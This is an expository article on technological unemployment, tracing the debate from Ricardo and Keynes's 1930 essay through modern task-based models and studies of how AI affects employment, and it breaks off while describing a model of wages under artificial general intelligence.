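# Technological unemployment and social protection, from Keynes's 1930 forecast to the AI debate

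## What Keynes meant by technological unemployment

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by labour-saving methods spreading faster than people find new uses for labour. A power loom or a computer program lets fewer people produce the same quantity of goods, and the rest stay unemployed if nobody has other work for them. People worried about this long before it had a name. Küsters and Schneider (2025) recount in *What is Technological Unemployment* that Aristotle imagined a shuttle that would weave by itself, and that economists in the early nineteenth century argued at length over the effects of machinery. Jean-Baptiste Say expected cheaper goods and the building of machines to create work for the people displaced. David Ricardo largely agreed until about 1820, then changed his mind and added a chapter to the last edition of his *Principles* conceding that workers had good reason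 to fear machinery.

Economists still disagree about technological unemployment. Some hold that new work absorbs the people whom machines displace, while others hold that demand for human labour can fall permanently. A third view is that total employment matters less than what happens to people who lose a trade in middle age and never earn as much again. Artificial intelligence has revived this debate, along with the questions of what governments should do for workers whose skills lose their value and who should pay for it.

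Most modern discussions start from a short essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People quote it mainly for the phrase "technological unemployment" and its failed forecast of a fifteen-hour working week.

### Where the name came from

Keynes told his readers that they were suffering from a new disease, technological unemployment, whose name some of them might not yet have heard. He probably did not invent the name, though later writers have often credited him with it. Küsters and Schneider trace it to Sumner Slichter, a labour economist at Cornell University, who used it in the American weekly *The New Republic* on 8 February 1928. Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides (2010), citing the historian Gregory Woirol in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, also give that article as the term's apparent first appearance. A little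 doubt remains because Keynes was trying out his essay's ideas in talks at Winchester College and in Cambridge in 1928, and only the October 1930 version was published.

By 1929 the term was in official use in the United States. The Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929), which reported to a presidential conference on unemployment, wrote of "what has come to be known as 'technological' unemployment" and asked for continuing attention to it. The alarm arose from the first extensive figures on output per worker, which, as Katselidis and colleagues describe, American agencies and economists published between 1926 and 1927. In some industries, those figures showed productivity rising while employment fell.

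Slichter was the gloomier of the two men. He believed that the business cycle had come under better control, so unemployment caused by technical progress, which booms and slumps had hidden, would now be "with us permanently". He wrote this twenty months before the Wall Street crash. The editors of *The New Republic* agreed. In an editorial reprinted in *The new industrial revolution and wages*, they granted the textbook point that workers gain from machinery in the long run, but observed that the short run "may continue for years".

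### The argument of the essay

Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment due to the discovery of ways to economise on labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Because the definition compares two rates, rapid invention does no harm if new uses appear equally fast, though even slow invention could do damage in an economy that had stopped finding them. The definition also concerns labour as a whole. A weaver who loses his job to a loom and soon finds work in a bicycle factory has been displaced, but a new use has been found for his labour.

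In a reappraisal of Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the economist Jörg Bibow points out that Keynes did not explain how new uses for labour come about (Bibow 2024). Bibow adds that the forecast also leaves out a general shortage of spending, the cause of unemployment on which Keynes built his *General Theory* six years later. Keynes blamed the slump around him partly on machines, but early in the essay he also accused the world's banking system of keeping interest rates too high.

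Keynes then reassured readers that this was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He didn't say how long the phase would last, and he gave hardly any argument that it must end. He moved straight on to the long run, in which he said mankind was solving its economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence. The phase might end in two different ways. New uses for labour could catch up, and everyone would go back to a full week's work, or people could come to want less work because they had enough. Keynes's picture of 2030 fits the second, and Küsters and Schneider find that many who invoke him treat the unemployment of 1930 and the leisure of 2030 as one condition.

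Keynes forecast that living standards in what he called the progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. This would take only modest compound growth, 1.4 per cent a year for a fourfold rise and 2.1 per cent for an eightfold one. He reasoned that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year even in Europe, while American factory output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925. He thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they had been taking.

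Keynes split human needs into two classes. Absolute needs, such as food and warmth, are those that people feel whatever their neighbours have. Relative needs are those whose satisfaction lifts a person above others. He admitted that relative needs may be insatiable, because the more others have, the more it takes to rise above them. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energies on other things. By contrast, the American Committee on Recent Economic Changes had looked at the same decade and seen an "almost insatiable appetite for goods and services". It remarked that people cannot consume leisure without also buying things to go with it, such as cars, cinema tickets and radios.

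Late in the essay, Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week of three-hour shifts, so that the remaining work would be "as widely shared as possible". His stated reason was to keep people content, rather than to spread wages. The "old Adam" in people would be so strong that everybody would need some work to be happy, and three hours a day would satisfy most of them. He did not discuss where the income of a person working three hours a day would come from. He assumed that people would be eight times better off "on the average", but an average can rise eightfold while many people get nothing. He came closest to the question when he remarked that it would still be reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself.

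Keynes worried more about idleness than poverty. He looked on the age of leisure "with dread" and expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He thought such breakdowns were already common among the wives of the well-to-do, who had lost their customary tasks to wealth and found nothing to replace them. He saw the rich as an advance guard for everyone else, and thought most of them had failed disastrously at living without a job. He quoted an old charwoman's epitaph for herself, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever and ever, and doubted that she would enjoy it.

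Keynes's forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. He said that how quickly it came true would depend on those two things, on a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and on the rate of saving.

### Output, hours and jobs

The race between saving labour and finding uses for it can be put as a piece of accounting. A country's output equals the number of jobs, times the hours each worker puts in, times output per hour. For small changes it follows that

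growth in jobs = growth in output − growth in output per hour − growth in hours per worker.

If a country's output grows by 2 per cent in a year and its output per hour grows by 3 per cent, the total hours worked fall by about 1 per cent. Suppose the country starts with 100 million jobs and a 40-hour week. If the average week stays the same, the country loses about a million jobs, even though it is richer than the year before. If the week shrinks by 1 per cent, to 39.6 hours, the number of jobs stays the same. After ten years at these rates, the country would have about 91 million jobs of 40 hours in the first case, and 100 million jobs of about 36 hours in the second.

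With the shorter week, output per worker rises by 2 per cent a year instead of 3, so workers in effect take a third of their productivity gain as time off and the rest as goods. If they insist on the full 3 per cent in weekly pay, employers' labour cost per unit sold rises, and some jobs may be lost after all.

The identity is limited because it is true by definition, so it doesn't show what causes what, and because its terms affect one another. Higher output per hour usually makes goods cheaper, so people buy more and output grows faster than it otherwise would. Anyone who calculates job losses by raising productivity while holding output fixed commits what economists call the lump of labour fallacy. The identity is still useful because it shows that anyone predicting whether a new machine will cause mass unemployment has to say what will happen to output and hours.

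### Technological and other unemployment

Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no work, want it and are looking for it, so a fall in the number of jobs does not always raise unemployment. If the million who lose their jobs all retire, none of them counts as unemployed. When a 60-year-old stops looking after a year of rejections, she leaves the labour force and the unemployment rate falls, even though she still has no job. The share of people in work is therefore often a better measure of displacement than the unemployment rate.

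Economists distinguish several kinds of unemployment among people who do keep looking for work. Frictional unemployment is the gap between jobs when suitable vacancies exist but take time to find. Cyclical unemployment comes from a fall in spending during a recession, and it recedes when spending recovers. In structural unemployment, there may be plenty of vacancies, but they require skills the jobless lack or are in places they cannot easily move to. Technological unemployment overlaps with all of these. Suppose an insurer installs software that does the work of its claims clerks. A clerk who finds a similar job in two months looks frictionally unemployed in the figures. If every insurer has bought the same software and the only firms hiring want nurses, the clerk looks structurally unemployed. Employers also often put off such a change until a recession, when thousands of other jobs disappear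 in the same month, and nobody can say with confidence whether the software or the recession caused the clerk's job loss.

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in 1939, arguing that cyclical unemployment is technological because waves of innovation drive the business cycle. Few have followed him that far, but the term is loose enough to allow his reading. Küsters and Schneider examined all 153 articles that mention technological unemployment in twelve leading economics journals and found most definitions brief and imprecise. Some writers apply the term to an individual or an occupation, while others apply it only when the national unemployment rate changes. Some require the unemployment to last, and others don't mention duration. So if machines put an occupation out of work but total unemployment stays the same, one economist will conclude that technological unemployment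 exists and another that it doesn't. Keynes's definition is a national one, since it refers to uses for labour in general. The American committee of 1929 was thinking of skilled workers who would have to learn new trades, and it called their hardship inevitable and the gain to society "real and permanent".

Keynes does not say in his essay what such workers should live on in the meantime. Rich countries now rely on a mixture of benefits and employment services. Social insurance is public cover against risks such as losing a job, usually funded by contributions from wages. Means-tested assistance goes to people whose income and savings fall below a set limit, whether or not they have contributed, and is generally funded by taxes. Job-placement and training programmes help people find vacancies or learn the skills they require. The right choice among these depends partly on the kind of unemployment.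 A benefit that lasts six months suits a clerk between two similar jobs much better than one whose occupation has disappeared.

### The forecast against the record

Keynes's forecast of income growth was quite accurate. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) estimates that Britain's real output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level. That is growth of 2.1 per cent a year, the top of Keynes's range, in a country that grew more slowly than most other advanced economies. Starting from 1931, a slump year, somewhat exaggerates the growth, though Crafts smooths the series with five-year averages. Britain also achieved this growth despite a world war, which Keynes had expressly assumed would not happen.

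Keynes expected working hours to fall much further than they have. His fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. British men in work averaged 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a fall of just over a quarter, whereas he had expected more than two thirds. If their hours kept falling at the same percentage rate, they would reach fifteen a week some time in the 2230s. Hours are also well above his forecast in other countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that yearly hours per worker in OECD countries ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 in 2024. It also reports that American output per hour in 2007 was about six times its 1930 level, but that yearly hours fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000.

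The forecast missed partly because its two halves, greater wealth and shorter hours, together required more productivity growth than technology delivered. Suppose the same share of the population worked. To be eight times richer on fifteen hours a week, instead of the forty-eight that British men then worked, people would need output per hour to rise nearly 26-fold. Even the fourfold forecast would need a 13-fold rise. The American sixfold rise, continued to 2030, comes to about tenfold. American men of working age did about 45 hours of paid work a week in 1930. Their successors in 2007 could have worked fifteen and still produced roughly twice as much, enough for a comfortable life by the standards of 1930 but a poor one by those of 2007. They either did not choose to work so little or were not offered the chance.

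Researchers still disagree about whether hours fall with growth at all. In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) assembled series for the whole world back to 1800 and found that yearly hours per worker fell from about 3,200 to 2,100. Output per hour rose 24-fold, while output per person rose about 15-fold. In this sense, they say, people took 35 to 40 per cent of the gain as leisure. They estimate that each 1 per cent rise in productivity goes with a 0.15 per cent fall in hours. At that rate, a sixfold rise in productivity would cut hours by about 24 per cent, close to what happened in the United States. Productivity would have to rise more than two-thousandfold to bring British hours down from 2,500 to 780. Andreescu and colleagues warn against treating the 0.15 estimate as a law of nature, but it shows how far Keynes's forecast lay from past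 experience.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, reject any link between national income and hours worked for people in their prime. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average about 30 now, because women's hours rose by enough to offset the fall in men's. Hours did decline among the young and the old, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions. Once they allow for these, national income no longer predicts how much people of those ages work. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because one measures hours per worker and the other measures hours per adult, which also reflects the wives who went out to work. Keynes, as Crafts notes, was plainly thinking of men, and men do work less than they did.

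Much of the added leisure also came in retirement, which Keynes was not considering. A British man aged 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. Crafts calculates that the time such a man could expect for leisure and unpaid work at home over the rest of his life grew by 58 per cent between those years. He estimates that Keynes would have predicted 53 per cent on the same basis, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw, so on this measure Keynes was too cautious. However, the result depends on counting housework with leisure. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, against 56.5 per cent in the Keynes-style forecast, because men whose wives had taken jobs were doing more of the cooking and cleaning.

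Longer retirement also helps to explain why people work long weeks before it. People who expect sixteen years without wages have to save for them, and a man who halves his hours at 55 gives up pension as well as pay. The more familiar explanations concern pay and wants. A higher wage makes people richer, so they can take more time off, but it also raises the pay they lose for each hour off. Keynes in effect assumed that the first effect would far outweigh the second. British time diaries suggest that for the best paid it has not. In 1974 highly educated men did less paid work than men with little education, 320 minutes a day against 356, averaged over all seven days, but by 2014 they did more, 332 against 318. New goods have also created new wants, perhaps helped by advertising, and people spend to keep up with one another. Keynes had allowed for that last motive when he called relative needs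 insatiable, but he seems to have underestimated how much ordinary spending it would drive.

Most workers cannot choose their hours, though all of these explanations assume they can. Andreescu and colleagues place the main fall in hours between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties grew strong enough to win shorter hours by contract and by law. They also estimate that output per hour is about the same in the United States, France, Germany and Sweden, yet Americans work markedly longer than Europeans. Gethin and Saez find that countries with high taxes on labour tend to have shorter hours, but that this link disappears once they account for regulation of working time and the spread of formal employment. These correlations do not prove that regulation shortened hours, since voters who have grown richer and want more leisure may be the ones who ask for the regulation. But they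 make it hard to believe that a fifteen-hour week would have arrived on its own.

Shorter hours played only a small part in keeping people employed. Output per hour rose sixfold and the working year became a fifth shorter, so if Americans had kept buying only what they bought in 1930, about one job in five would have remained. The number of jobs grew instead, because total output rose far more than output per hour.

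## The case that new work absorbs displaced workers

Most economists have held that labour-saving machines help create jobs to replace those they destroy. Their usual example is American farming, which employed about 41 per cent of the country's workers in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000. Other industries, many of them new, hired the children and grandchildren of farm workers, so the century did not end with a third of the workforce unemployed.

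The argument starts with the money a machine saves. When a firm makes the same goods with fewer workers, the saving goes to customers as lower prices, to owners as profit, or to the remaining workers as higher pay. Whoever gets the money can spend or invest it, and firms must then hire people to produce what they buy. Early nineteenth-century economists developed several versions of this argument. Karl Marx, who was mostly scornful of these versions, called them collectively compensation theory.

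### The compensation mechanisms

Lower prices are the oldest and most familiar mechanism. Vivarelli (2012), in *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, traces it to the eighteenth-century Scottish economist James Steuart, who wrote that machines which took bread from hundreds also gave "bread to thousands". Machines cut production costs, competition forces firms to lower their prices, and customers either buy more of the cheaper good or spend what they save on something else. The mechanism requires real competition, since a few dominant firms can keep much of the saving.

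Reabsorbing displaced workers also requires that total spending not fall. Suppose a mill dismisses workers who earned £1 million a year and cuts its prices by the same amount. Its customers have £1 million more for other purchases, but the dismissed workers have £1 million less, so spending on everything else has not changed. John Stuart Mill made this objection, and Malthus and Sismondi had made similar ones before him. The usual modern reply is that a central bank can lower interest rates, or a government can spend more, until demand is high enough to employ everyone who wants work. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on good policy as well as markets.

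When prices do not fall at once, an innovating firm earns extra profit until its competitors catch up, and its owners can invest the money in more capacity and hire people to run it. This creates jobs only if they invest reasonably soon and in something that needs workers. Corrocher, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation and the labor market*, point out that delay alone can cause lasting unemployment, because innovation never stops. If machines displace 1 per cent of workers every year and each takes two years to find new work, about 2 per cent of the workforce will always be unemployed for this reason, even though everyone eventually finds a job.

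Building machines also takes labour, and Jean-Baptiste Say thought this work "gives occupation to the hands they throw out of employ". Marx replied that nobody would buy a machine that took as much labour to build as it saved. If a loom replaces workers who would have earned £50,000 over its lifetime, and its builders' wages also come to £50,000, the mill owner gains nothing by buying it. Making machines can therefore replace only some of the lost jobs. Corrocher and colleagues add that machine makers automate too, and that firms often buy new machines only to replace worn-out ones, which adds no work for the machine makers.

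Lower wages can also bring displaced workers back into employment. These workers compete for the remaining jobs, pay falls, and firms find it worthwhile to hire more people. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied this reasoning to technological unemployment, and several leading economists of the 1930s followed him. It works only if firms can easily use more labour alongside their existing equipment, and if the wage cuts do not reduce spending so much that firms lose customers. Even then, it replaces unemployment with low pay. Vivarelli also describes an opposite mechanism, in which unions win part of the productivity gain as higher wages and their members spend it. He thinks this worked well in the 1950s and 1960s but has since become much weaker.

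New products are probably the most important mechanism. Even Marx accepted that machinery leads to "entirely new branches of production, creating new fields of labor". To absorb displaced workers, though, new goods must add to what people buy, and some mostly replace older goods, as digital cameras replaced film. New goods also differ in how much labour they need, and Vivarelli judges that the car created far more work than the home computer did. Some new products, such as robots, also save labour at the firms that buy them.

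Some of these mechanisms are always at work to some extent, but how many of the lost jobs they replace is an open question. *Innovation and Employment* (Vivarelli, 2007), an earlier survey of the theory and evidence, concluded that nobody can assume in advance that they will replace them all.

### The lump of labour fallacy

Critics often say that people who worry about automation have fallen for the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. The British economist David Schloss described it in the 1890s, when criticising workers who held back their output to leave more work for others. The idea that immigrants, or women taking paid jobs, must put someone else out of work rests on the same mistake, because new workers also create work for others by spending their wages.

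It is a fallacy to assume that the amount of work is fixed, but rejecting that assumption doesn't prove that new jobs will replace the lost ones, because the amount of work can fall as well as rise. If machines take over 20 of every 100 jobs, the economy might create 10 new ones, or 20, or 30. Ricardo did not assume a fixed amount of work when he conceded that workers had reason to fear machinery. Even if people always have something useful left to do, it may not pay enough to live on. To show that new work will absorb displaced workers, an economist has to show that the compensation mechanisms are strong enough in the case at hand. The history of farming is evidence that they often have been.

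### Automation task by task

The most influential modern version of the argument comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a long list of tasks, such as sewing a seam or checking an invoice. Firms give each task to people or to machines, depending on which is cheaper. Total wages then depend on two things:

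total wages = national income × labour share

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, depends on how many production tasks people do. Suppose production consists of 100 tasks, each taking 1 per cent of all spending, and people do 70 of them. The labour share is then 70 per cent. If machines take over one of those 70 tasks, the share drops to 69 per cent, and total wages fall by 1.4 per cent as long as national income stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

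National income rises, however, because the machines are cheaper than the workers were. The economy can now produce more with the same people and equipment, which raises the demand for labour in all the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much cheaper the machines are. In the example, a machine that costs 10 per cent less than the workers raises national income by only about 0.1 per cent, and total wages still fall by about 1.3 per cent. A machine that costs a tenth as much as the workers raises national income by about 2.3 per cent, because firms use far more of a task that has become so much cheaper, and total wages rise by 0.9 per cent. Total wages are unchanged when the machine costs a little under a quarter of what the workers did.

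Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they are just good enough to replace people but raise productivity very little. Supermarket self-checkout is a plausible example. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but customers do the scanning, often more slowly, and groceries hardly get cheaper. A less capable machine can therefore be worse for workers than a more capable one, contrary to the common fear that the most capable technology does the most harm.

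The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. If one such task replaces an old one that machines did, the labour share in the example returns to 70 per cent, and national income is larger than before. In the model, new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, while automation always lowers the labour share and may raise or lower the demand for labour. The optimistic view therefore depends mainly on new tasks, and it is weaker if AI turns out to do those too.

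Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on American industries to infer the size of each effect. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They did not find that the effects balance automatically. Economists who have estimated the balance for industrial robots have reached conflicting results.

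Corrocher and colleagues regard the model as a modern form of the old compensation theory. The productivity effect is the theory's mechanism of lower prices, and new tasks are a narrower version of its new products. They complain that the model leaves out Keynes's concern that people and firms may not spend enough to employ everyone. The criticism seems fair, but it applies mainly to slumps, and the model is more useful for judging whether technology favours workers over several decades. A fall in total wages may also mean lower pay rather than fewer jobs, depending on how easily wages adjust.

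### When cheaper goods create jobs

The productivity effect can be strong enough for an industry to hire more people while it automates. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows that the outcome depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. An industry's employment equals the quantity it sells times the labour in each unit. Suppose new machinery halves the labour per unit, and the price halves as well. If the demand elasticity is *e*, customers buy 2 to the power of *e* times as much, so

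employment after = employment before × 0.5 × 2^*e*

When each unit takes half the labour, the industry's employment falls by about 29 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1 it does not change, because customers buy twice as much. At 1.5 it rises by about 41 per cent.

The example assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed per unit. That is realistic only if wages make up nearly all the cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If wages are half the cost and other costs stay the same, halving the labour cuts the price by only a quarter, and the elasticity of demand must be at least about 2.4 for the industry to avoid losing jobs.

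An industry's demand elasticity also changes over time. Bessen attributes this to people having many possible uses for a good and valuing some far more than others. A person's first set of clothes is worth a great deal, while cotton curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. Suppose a hypothetical town has 100 possible uses for a roll of cloth, worth from £1 to £100 in steps of £1, and people buy a roll for every use worth more than the price. The only cost is labour, at £10 an hour, and the time needed to make a roll keeps halving.

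| Hours of labour per roll | Price per roll | Rolls sold | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | £80 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | £40 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | £20 | 80 | 160 |
| 1 | £10 | 90 | 90 |

When the price first halves, sales triple and the weavers have 50 percent more work. When the price halves again, sales grow by only a third, and a third of the work disappears. Further progress destroys more jobs because people already have nearly all the cloth they want.

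American industries followed much the same path. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Bessen's estimate of the demand elasticity for cotton cloth falls from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it falls from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, particularly after 1995. Bessen calls the elasticities very rough, and they come from fitting a simple curve to a long period when much else was changing, but the fall in all three industries is so large that its direction is hard to doubt.

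Bessen's argument in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) applies to AI only if AI leaves people some work in the industry, because extra sales create no jobs there once machines do all the work. He found that complete automation of an occupation had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he could name only one, lift operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Some others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service. He expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs because the AI of 2019 was so bad at many of the other parts, and for that reason he limited his forecast to the next ten or twenty years. Even where total employment holds up, he expected many workers to face disruptive moves into new industries and occupations.

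### Counting new kinds of work

Mature industries eventually shed workers, so the optimistic view depends on a steady supply of new kinds of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured that supply for the United States from 1940 to 2018. Americans write their job titles on census forms in their own words, and Census Bureau clerks sort the answers using an index of roughly 30,000 titles. When the clerks keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before and discarded rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when the index already had "software developer". The remaining titles included airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, wind turbine technician in 2010 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018.

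Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that were not in the 1940 index. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of people in each title. They assumed that workers in an occupation are spread evenly over its titles, so if a quarter of an occupation's titles are new, they count a quarter of its workers as doing new work. They checked this against the full 1940 records and found that occupations with more new titles had more people, though the number of people rose less than proportionally.

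A new title doesn't always mean a new activity, either. The index gained "sommelier" in 2010, but waiters had been choosing wine for diners long before. Many new titles are specialities within old trades, such as the electrician who installs solar panels. This hardly weakens the argument about employment, since a growing speciality gives people work too. But the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller part in low-paid services, where workers without a college education have mostly had to look for new work.

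To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues also compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not lead to new titles and tended to reduce employment in the occupations they matched. To check that inventions were causing the changes, they traced the patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held.

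If automation does not itself create new kinds of work, displaced workers will need other inventions to create jobs at the same time, or demand to grow for other reasons, such as an ageing population that needs more care. Autor and colleagues find signs that automation has eliminated more jobs since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation has not created more to match, though they warn that their measures are too coarse for them to be sure.

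### Why losses may appear before gains

New work may also appear in official statistics later than job losses do. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, November 2026) argues that payroll figures record job losses at existing firms promptly but miss much of the early work in new ones. A founder may spend a year or more developing a product alone or with contractors before hiring anyone. During that time, the statistics include the clerk a bank has laid off but not the business that will later employ someone like her. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company.

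Esposito and Zhang's historical evidence covers the spread of computers in the United States between 1978 and 1998. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year as employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms as a group lost nearly a million. Firms that started in 1978 or later provided 42 per cent of all payroll jobs by 1998. Each year's new firms still had about 80 per cent of their original jobs five years later, so the new jobs were not mostly short-lived. These figures show that new firms matter, but the method produces some of the contrast with existing firms. A firm with no employees last year can only add jobs this year, while the existing firms include all those that shrink or close. A similar pattern might have appeared without computers, and Esposito and Zhang accept that the totals do not isolate the effect of technology.

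They therefore compared 84 industries that differed in how closely automation patents matched their workers' tasks, tracking firms that existed before 1977 separately from newer ones. By 1982, employment at older firms in industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had fallen behind by 4.95 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment. The standard error was 1.84, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. By 1998 the estimated gap had grown to 9.39 per cent, and newer firms in the exposed industries had gained an extra 5.94 per cent, but the standard errors on these estimates are 6.57 and 7.17. The true gain at newer firms could easily be zero, or much larger than the estimate. The estimated gain would replace only about two thirds of the jobs lost at older firms, although some displaced workers may have found work in other industries. The results therefore support the early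 losses well but not the later recovery, which matters more to the argument.

Esposito and Zhang also built a model of AI in which firms automate tasks while entrepreneurs start new projects. In their simulations, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and starting a project takes less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once and existing firms need time to expand, paid hours drop by 4.6 per cent and recover after about three years. If the gain spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to how AI is spreading, hours fall by at most 0.23 per cent and recover in just under seven years. After fifteen years, hours are slightly above their starting level in both cases, though they stay slightly below it under a different assumption about how much leisure people want as they grow richer.

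These small dips offer limited reassurance, because wages in the model always adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate has it. When adoption is sudden, real wages first fall by about 9 per cent and people choose to work less, so nobody is unemployed in Keynes's sense. The simulations can suggest how the speed of adoption affects the depth of a dip, but they cannot show that displaced workers will find jobs, because the model assumes they will.

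The point about measurement is stronger, since it doesn't depend on that assumption. Esposito and Zhang found that if work on new products reaches the statistics one to three years late, the 0.23 per cent dip would appear as one of 0.6 to 1.0 per cent, and the recovery would appear to take up to twelve years instead of seven. They also note that the number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls in their data grew by 0.89 million. Payroll figures therefore leave out a good deal of work, though most of these businesses are part-time and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase.

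Payroll data cannot so far confirm that new work absorbs workers displaced by AI. Up to early 2026, American industries whose work is more exposed to AI had neither significantly larger job losses at existing workplaces nor more hiring at new ones. Esposito and Zhang's model produces this result when AI spreads slowly, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had had no effect on employment. They expect any effect to appear first within particular occupations, especially in the hiring of newcomers.

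## The case that demand for human labour can fall for good

Economists who think demand for human labour can fall permanently usually accept that machines make a country richer and that richer people buy more. They doubt that producing the extra goods will always take many people. In the past, machines could do only some of what people do, so the extra spending eventually went to things that needed human workers. If machines could do nearly everything, it might go to things that don't need them.

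### Ricardo on machinery

In the chapter "On Machinery", added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, Ricardo gave an early worked example of how a machine can leave its owner no worse off and the workers much poorer. A capitalist who farms and makes basic goods has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The owner consumes £2,000 of this as profit and keeps £13,000 to pay for the next year's labour.

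One year the owner has half the workers build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of food and necessaries, because only the other half of the workers were producing them. His total wealth has not changed, and he still takes his £2,000 profit. That leaves £5,500 for wages instead of £13,000, so he can employ fewer than half as many people. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 of goods a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and pay the same profit.

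In Ricardo's example, the owner's profit stays at £2,000, and Ricardo expected it to buy more as goods became cheaper. The owner therefore has no reason to care that total output has halved. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was not based on "prejudice and error".

The example assumes that wages come out of a stock of goods saved beforehand, an idea economists later dropped. Ricardo also didn't think the loss had to last. Cheaper goods would let owners save more each year, and he expected those savings to restore the demand for labour fairly soon. He imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions came gradually and mostly affected how people invested new savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. He did think demand for labour would grow more and more slowly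 relative to capital. His chapter therefore shows that owners can profit from a change that harms workers, but it doesn't show that the harm is permanent.

### Leontief's horses and Susskind's tasks

In another of Ricardo's examples, a farmer replaces fifty of his hundred men with horses, because the food that fed the men can feed horses that produce more. In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born American economist, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as horses had lost their place on farms, where tractors first reduced their role and then ended it.

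The number of horses and mules in the United States grew for most of the nineteenth century, even as railways spread, because goods still needed carting to and from the station. There were more than 20 million at the start of the twentieth century, but only about 3 million by 1960. Decades of rising demand had given little sign of this decline. Horses could still pull carts in 1960, but the work was seldom worth the cost of feed and a stable.

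Unlike horses, people own property and vote. That affects who receives the income from machines, but not what an employer will pay for an hour of labour. A more serious difference is that people can learn new tasks, which the British economist Daniel Susskind addressed in *A World Without Work* (2020). He agreed that growth creates demand for new tasks, but pointed out that optimists assume people will be better placed than machines to do them. He called this the superiority assumption. If cheaper clothes leave people with more money to spend at restaurants, but machines cook and serve the meals, the extra work creates no jobs for former weavers. Susskind expected demand for human work to wither gradually as machines took over more tasks. Even if some tasks were left for people, he argued, there might be too few to employ everybody who wanted a job.

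### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model in which automation raises wages for a long time and then reverses most of the gain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they treat production as a list of tasks, but they divide jobs into much smaller ones, such as reading the expression on a student's face. As technology improves, machines become able to do tasks that require more computing, while people alone do the rest. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

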